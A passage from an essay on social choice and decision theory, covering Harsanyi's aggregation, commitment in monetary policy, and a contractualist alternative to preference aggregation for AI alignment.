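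Taking a fresh average can disadvantage altruists, however. If Ann already cares about Bob's welfare as much as her own, and Bob cares only about himself, averaging their utilities gives Ann's welfare a weight of one quarter and Bob's three quarters. Demski worries that this punishes people for caring about others before they join the coalition. Another participant in the discussion saw nothing wrong with the result, since Bob's gains are part of what Ann wants. That seems right if the aim is to satisfy Ann's preferences as they are. But if people can foresee the rule, it gives them a reason to stay selfish, which a coalition has to worry about even if an outside observer doesn't.

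A coalition can also refuse members. If someone always wants the opposite of whatever the group chooses, then once she joins, no change is better for everyone, and the Pareto principle gives no guidance. The other members have no reason to let her in, but the impartial observer must still allow for the chance of being her. This freedom to exclude people is dangerous, however, because a coalition can also use it against those who are merely weak.

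The terms also depend on when people agree to them. Suppose a coin toss will put either Ann or Bob in charge of a machine that can make 1 unit of utility for its operator or 10 units for the other person. Before the toss, both would agree that the operator should serve the other, since each then expects 5 units instead of 0.5. After the toss, the operator has nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. This is a two-person version of counterfactual mugging. Harsanyi's observer is the extreme case, a coalition whose members settle the terms before they know anything about who they will be, whereas real people already know most of this when they negotiate.

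### When people predict the planner

A planner who has the right weights can still choose badly if she treats the public's expectations as independent of her choice. The table adds illustrative utilities to Broome's example of the money supply.

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't expand** | no change: 0 | depression: −10 |
| **Expand** | higher employment: 5 | inflation: −3 |

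Expansion is better by 5 in the first column and by 7 in the second. But suppose the public predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever policy the government chooses. The conditional expectations are then

don't expand: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1

expand: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 5 = −2.2.

Restraint has the higher figure when the public is right more than five times in six. In that case, an evidential decision theorist would follow the figures and hold back, while a causal decision theorist would expand, as in the twin dilemma.

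Economists mostly side with the causal theorist about the choice itself, but they don't conclude that governments should be free to expand. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that a government does better by binding itself beforehand. If it remains free to choose, the public correctly expects it to expand, and the result is −3. If it visibly gives up the power to expand before people form their expectations, they expect restraint, and the result is 0. Because binding itself influences what people expect, a causal theorist can recommend it without treating the later decision as evidence of what they expected. This is a standard argument for strict monetary rules and independent central banks.

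A promise isn't enough, because people can predict that the government will break it. A binding rule has a drawback, since it would stop the government from expanding the money supply even in an unforeseen crisis. A government that faces the same public year after year may instead choose not to expand the money supply in order to protect its reputation, giving up a one-time gain of 5 to avoid repeated payoffs of −3.

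The planner in this story gets the poor result because people know how she decides, even if she is perfectly benevolent and the figures are correct sums of her citizens' utilities. A defender of the outside view can have her choose between constitutions instead of policies, as Savage's cook chose between plans. But this works only if she can bind her later self, who is part of the society she is planning for.

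Citizens who know the formula can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Under range scaling, the mountains beat the coast by 1.5 to 1.4. If Bob claims that the mountains are worth only 3 to him, their total falls to 1.3, so the planner chooses the coast and Bob gains 5 units of utility. Ann can exaggerate too, and then the planner will be adding up numbers that don't match either citizen's preferences.

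### The contractualist alternative

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject aggregated preference as the target for AI systems. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make these systems act in accordance with people's values, often cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should serve its user without harming others.

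Part of the objection is that a preference can answer several different questions. Most users might say they would enjoy a program that writes copyrighted stories, and some of them might also think it wrong to offer one. A planner who adds up the first set of answers will learn what people would enjoy, but not what they think is acceptable. A contractualist could give copyright holders a veto, on the grounds that they could reasonably reject the majority's preference.

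Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can rank all their own options, let alone compare them with other people's. They argue that even if someone could design an impartial planner, no developer with a realistic chance of building it would have an incentive to do so, and that the planner would concentrate enormous power. Norms are less demanding, since largely self-interested parties can accept them for mutual benefit.

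One worry is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. Users can decide for themselves when their system hardly affects outsiders. When a system could do serious harm, people have a strong interest in agreeing on minimal safety standards, which should be easier than agreeing on a scale for ranking every outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that failure to agree could still lead to destructive conflict or let some parties exploit others.

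A follower of Harsanyi can answer that his theorem also applies to norms. Harsanyi called himself a rule utilitarian, and d'Aspremont and Mongin note that the alternatives in the theorem can be sets of rules and lotteries over them. If a group ranks possible norms coherently and respects unanimous preferences about them, a weighted sum of its members' utilities again represents its ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reject this argument because they deny that rationality requires a complete ranking, for groups or for individuals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the coherence axioms, and much less about whether the options are called norms or outcomes.

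Hypothetical agreement is the harder part of their proposal to defend. What people would agree to depends on what each of them would have without an agreement, as in the example of Ann's private holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for a fair starting position, but they leave open whether fairness requires only mutual benefit from that position or also reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Whoever works out the hypothetical agreement has to settle this and estimate what everyone would say, which is much of what the planner had to do. The task is smaller, though, because choosing a rule for cars at a junction requires far less knowledge of people's lives than ranking whole societies.
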